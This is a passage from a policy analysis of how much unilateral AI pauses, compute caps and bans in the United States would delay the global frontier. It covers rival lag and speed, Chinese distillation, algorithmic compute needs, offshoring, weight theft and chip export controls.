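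A limit could also require companies to use older models for research. In August the AI Futures Project suggested allowing only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) write that a cap on research compute would have an immediate effect, while limits on which models researchers may use would slow progress more in the long term. They would prefer both.

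### A three-month wait, a year's pause and an indefinite ban

How long any of these measures would delay the world also depends on foreign rivals. In the simple model of frontier delay, the leader stops for P months while a rival L months behind keeps going at a fraction s of the leader's normal speed. Suppose the leader would have reached a given level x months after the stop began if it had kept going. The frontier then reaches that level P months late or (L + x)/s − x months late, whichever is smaller.

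The table uses x = 12. It therefore shows the delay to AI that would otherwise have arrived one year after the stop began.

| Rival's lag | Rival's speed | 3-month stop | 12-month stop | Indefinite ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 0.75 | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 3 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 1 | 3 months | 7 months | 7 months |
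| 7 months | 0.75 | 3 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 3 months | 12 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 1 | 3 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 0.75 | 3 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |

A three-month stop would delay the frontier by the full three months, because even a rival four months behind and moving at full speed would reach the same point after the leader. The table shows the delay from a complete stop, but Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would let researchers keep working with older models, so a single wait would cause less delay.

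If the leader pauses for 12 months, the rival's lag matters most when the rival can keep advancing at full speed. A rival seven months behind would then limit the delay to seven months and be five months ahead when the pause ended. At half speed, the same rival would still be one month behind when the leader resumed, so the pause would delay the global frontier by the full year.

The delay from an indefinite ban depends most on the rival's speed. If the rival is seven months behind, halving its speed raises the delay from 7 months to 26. Tripling the rival's lag from 4 months to 12 adds only 8 months of delay if it moves at full speed. With a slow rival, the delay also keeps growing as the ban continues. At half speed, AI that would have arrived two years into the ban would be 38 months late.

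A government might not keep the ban once it was about to lose its lead. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American work stopped. That implies China would progress at between a third and two-thirds of normal American speed. On these figures, the United States could gain "at most a year or so" by slowing down unilaterally without falling behind.

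A country could keep its lead for longer by slowing down than by stopping. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. The American laboratory could then slow to slightly more than half its speed without letting the Chinese one catch up.

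The 15 percent cap might slow research by about that much. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. The cap would cut that compute to slightly less than a quarter of its original amount. If research speed depends on compute as Parrack supposes, the company would take about two years to develop AI that it would otherwise have developed in one, and its lead over China would hardly shrink. But Parrack's 1.9 is an assumption about how well research can be divided among more machines, and the calculation ignores anything the Chinese laboratory could copy.

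### How much Chinese progress depends on American releases

If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on newer American models, a limit in the United States would slow them too.

*America First*, an August 2026 essay, concludes that slowing AI development in the United States might slow it worldwide, even without a treaty. People in the AI industry often say that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, and that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. The essay points out that these claims are in tension, because a company that copies the leader can stay close behind but may not be able to go ahead alone.

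The essay describes its argument as speculation without much empirical support, based mostly on "a few interesting tweets". It proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's abilities comes from American models, but nobody has a reliable way to do this. It also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use.

Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. The rest of the evidence on copying is too mixed to show how much Chinese laboratories would slow down without it.

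A limit could also lead followers to do more of their own research. As long as American companies publish stronger models, copying them is cheaper than repeating the research. If the releases stopped, a Chinese laboratory could move the engineers and chips it uses for copying to its own research.

Suppose a rival is seven months behind and gets half its progress from copying. If an indefinite ban ended all the copying and the rival didn't adjust, it would move at half speed, and the ban would delay the x = 12 level by 26 months. If the rival made a fairly modest adjustment, redirecting enough effort to make up for half of the loss, it would move at three-quarters speed and the delay would be 13 months.

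Followers might also get more money once they had a chance to take the lead. Chinese progress in early 2027 will provide some evidence, though the effects of the rental rule and the defenses against distillation will be hard to separate.

*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists the effect of American progress on Chinese progress as an open question that matters for whether regulation would make the United States lose its lead. It also notes that some laboratories publish their research and share their models, so Chinese companies can learn a lot without stealing anything. If a law limited only research, Chinese companies would still have all the existing papers and open models.

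### How much compute new ideas need

A follower working alone would need to find new algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of its chips. If finding them takes enormous amounts of compute, export controls could keep a rival slow after an American stop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into the original research behind each of 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3.

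Many innovations needed very little computing power. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran on one machine with eight chips. They took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which a single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed could do in about 28 hours. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more than eight H100s. They could also have developed about half under a cap on total computing set at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

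Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. This suggests China could keep inventing new methods after an American stop. It also means a cap on compute in the United States would leave a lot of research unaffected.

However, the estimates leave out much of the work. Barnett counted the computing reported in successful papers, but not failed experiments or later tests on larger models. He also had no data on methods that closed laboratories kept secret, or on later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully.

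Compute may matter more in the future. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would be a serious obstacle for a university but not for a large Chinese company.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a laboratory with more compute also gains an algorithmic advantage, because it can run more experiments and so find more improvements. This is compatible with Barnett's findings, since a laboratory may need many chips to find an improvement by trial and error even if the experiment that succeeds needs only a few. A Chinese laboratory without American models to copy could probably keep making progress, though more slowly than one with several times as many chips.

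Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit on the size of training runs. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If a law allowed only a tenth of the compute that some level of AI now requires, developers could reach that level legally in about two years. The wait would be longer if the limit also slowed algorithmic research. An indefinite ban on large training runs would therefore have to become stricter over time to keep blocking the same capabilities.

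### Moving laboratories abroad

A ban in one country could also create new rivals by driving its laboratories and researchers abroad. A relocated American laboratory would have one advantage over a Chinese one, because it would start with everything its staff already knew.

Suppose a laboratory took nine months to reopen abroad and then worked at four-fifths of its old speed. It would reach the x = 12 level after 24 months, instead of the 12 it would have taken without the ban. A Chinese rival that started seven months behind and moved at half the laboratory's old speed would take 38 months, so the relocation would cut the frontier delay from 26 months to 12.

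Moving an AI laboratory would be much harder than moving a few cryptographers was in the 1990s. Its researchers could take their knowledge with them, and small experiments would need few chips, but training and running a frontier model requires very large data centers, most of which are in the United States. The US government could combine a domestic ban with a refusal to license exports of the chips needed to build more data centers abroad, to prevent offshoring.

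Some American companies already have data centers and research staff in other countries. How much work they could continue there would depend on whether the law covered foreign subsidiaries. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* identifies two particularly important unknowns: this question and whether laboratories can effectively move to another jurisdiction. Researchers could also leave to join foreign companies, which would speed up those companies even if no laboratory moved.

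### Unreleased models and AI that does research

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so the frontier is ahead of the best public models. If American companies' internal models were three months ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies' were one month ahead, a seven-month lag between public models would be a nine-month lag between internal ones. Keeping a model internal would also make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, because they couldn't distill it without access.

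*America First* suggests that American companies could agree to slow their public releases while continuing to make progress internally, which would slow foreign copying and preserve their lead. This would delay public access to stronger models but not the global frontier, because the companies would still have built them. Slower releases would also not reduce the danger of accidents with internal models.

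An unreleased model is also valuable only as long as nobody steals it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take the weights or the secret methods behind them, and American laboratories are not currently on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. In the formula, if a rival steals the leader's best model at the start of a stop, the lag falls to zero. If the thief could then advance at full speed, the stop would not delay the world at all. If the thief could advance only at half speed, an indefinite ban would still delay the x = 12 level by a year.

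This is an argument for slowing down as well as against it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead if it held back capabilities while improving security, because full-speed research might produce very powerful models that China could steal almost immediately.

A lead of a few months could represent much more progress if AI helps with research. A laboratory with better models can use them to write code, run experiments and develop the next model faster. If American research doubled in speed and Chinese research did not, each month of China's lag would represent twice as much progress as before. If the United States then stopped, China would need twice as long to close a lag of the same number of months.

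Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI systems. In August, IFP had found good evidence that AI was taking over research tasks, but less evidence about how much this sped up general capabilities. It also considered that fully automating research might only maintain the current rate of progress, for example if researchers ran short of useful data.

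Chinese laboratories also use AI in their research, including American models when they can get them. If a halt stopped Americans from improving their models, Chinese researchers could still improve theirs and use each new version in their research. Their speed might then rise during a long halt, in which case the table would overstate the delay because it uses a constant speed. Their shortage of chips would limit this effect, since running many AI systems as researchers takes a lot of compute.

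### Whether chip controls make pacing affordable

Some supporters of pacing also want tighter controls on China. According to Rhodium Group, they argue that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can safely slow its own research only if China slows down too. Chip controls would slow China down without its agreement.

Anthropic claims that the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens the chip controls and stops large-scale distillation. Under the formula, a leader that far ahead could stop for one to two years before a rival moving at full speed caught up, or two to four years if the rival moved at half speed.

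Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. Chinese laboratories compete with it for customers, often at lower prices, and it accuses several of them of distilling its models. Controls that kept chips from Chinese buyers could also leave more for American companies. The argument may still be right, but it needs support from independent sources.

The lower end of Anthropic's range seems reachable. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, and strict enforcement of the chip controls could extend that lag by up to about six months by late 2027. Ending distillation might add a few more months, though the effects may overlap. A 24-month lead would require much more, such as a compute advantage that kept widening the gap in algorithms. Nothing since 2022 shows that happening.

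Amodei wants export controls alongside his proposed limits. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three export control bills. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and distillation to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research.

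One objection is that China could concentrate its compute, while American companies divide theirs among competing projects. A single laboratory with all of China's chips might have about as much compute as Google. Beijing would have to take the chips from paying customers and get rival companies to work together, but an American halt might give it a reason to try.

The export controls could also fail during a pause. If smuggling increased or Washington resumed large chip sales, China would speed up while American research was still restricted. Rhodium Group thinks American policy will most likely be muddled, because of fears of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House. Given the record since 2022, a pause that depended on four or five years of strict enforcement would be unlikely to work, though a pause of a few months would depend on enforcement much less.

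Tighter controls might make China less willing to slow down voluntarily. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would respond to American limits with limits of its own, because it also wants AI development to be safe. Chinese leaders might be less willing to reciprocate if the United States were also trying to cut off their supply of chips. Anthropic takes the opposite view, that China is more likely to engage on safety if the United States has a large lead. No comparable case could settle this question.

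Supporters of pacing also disagree about whether a year or two would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.
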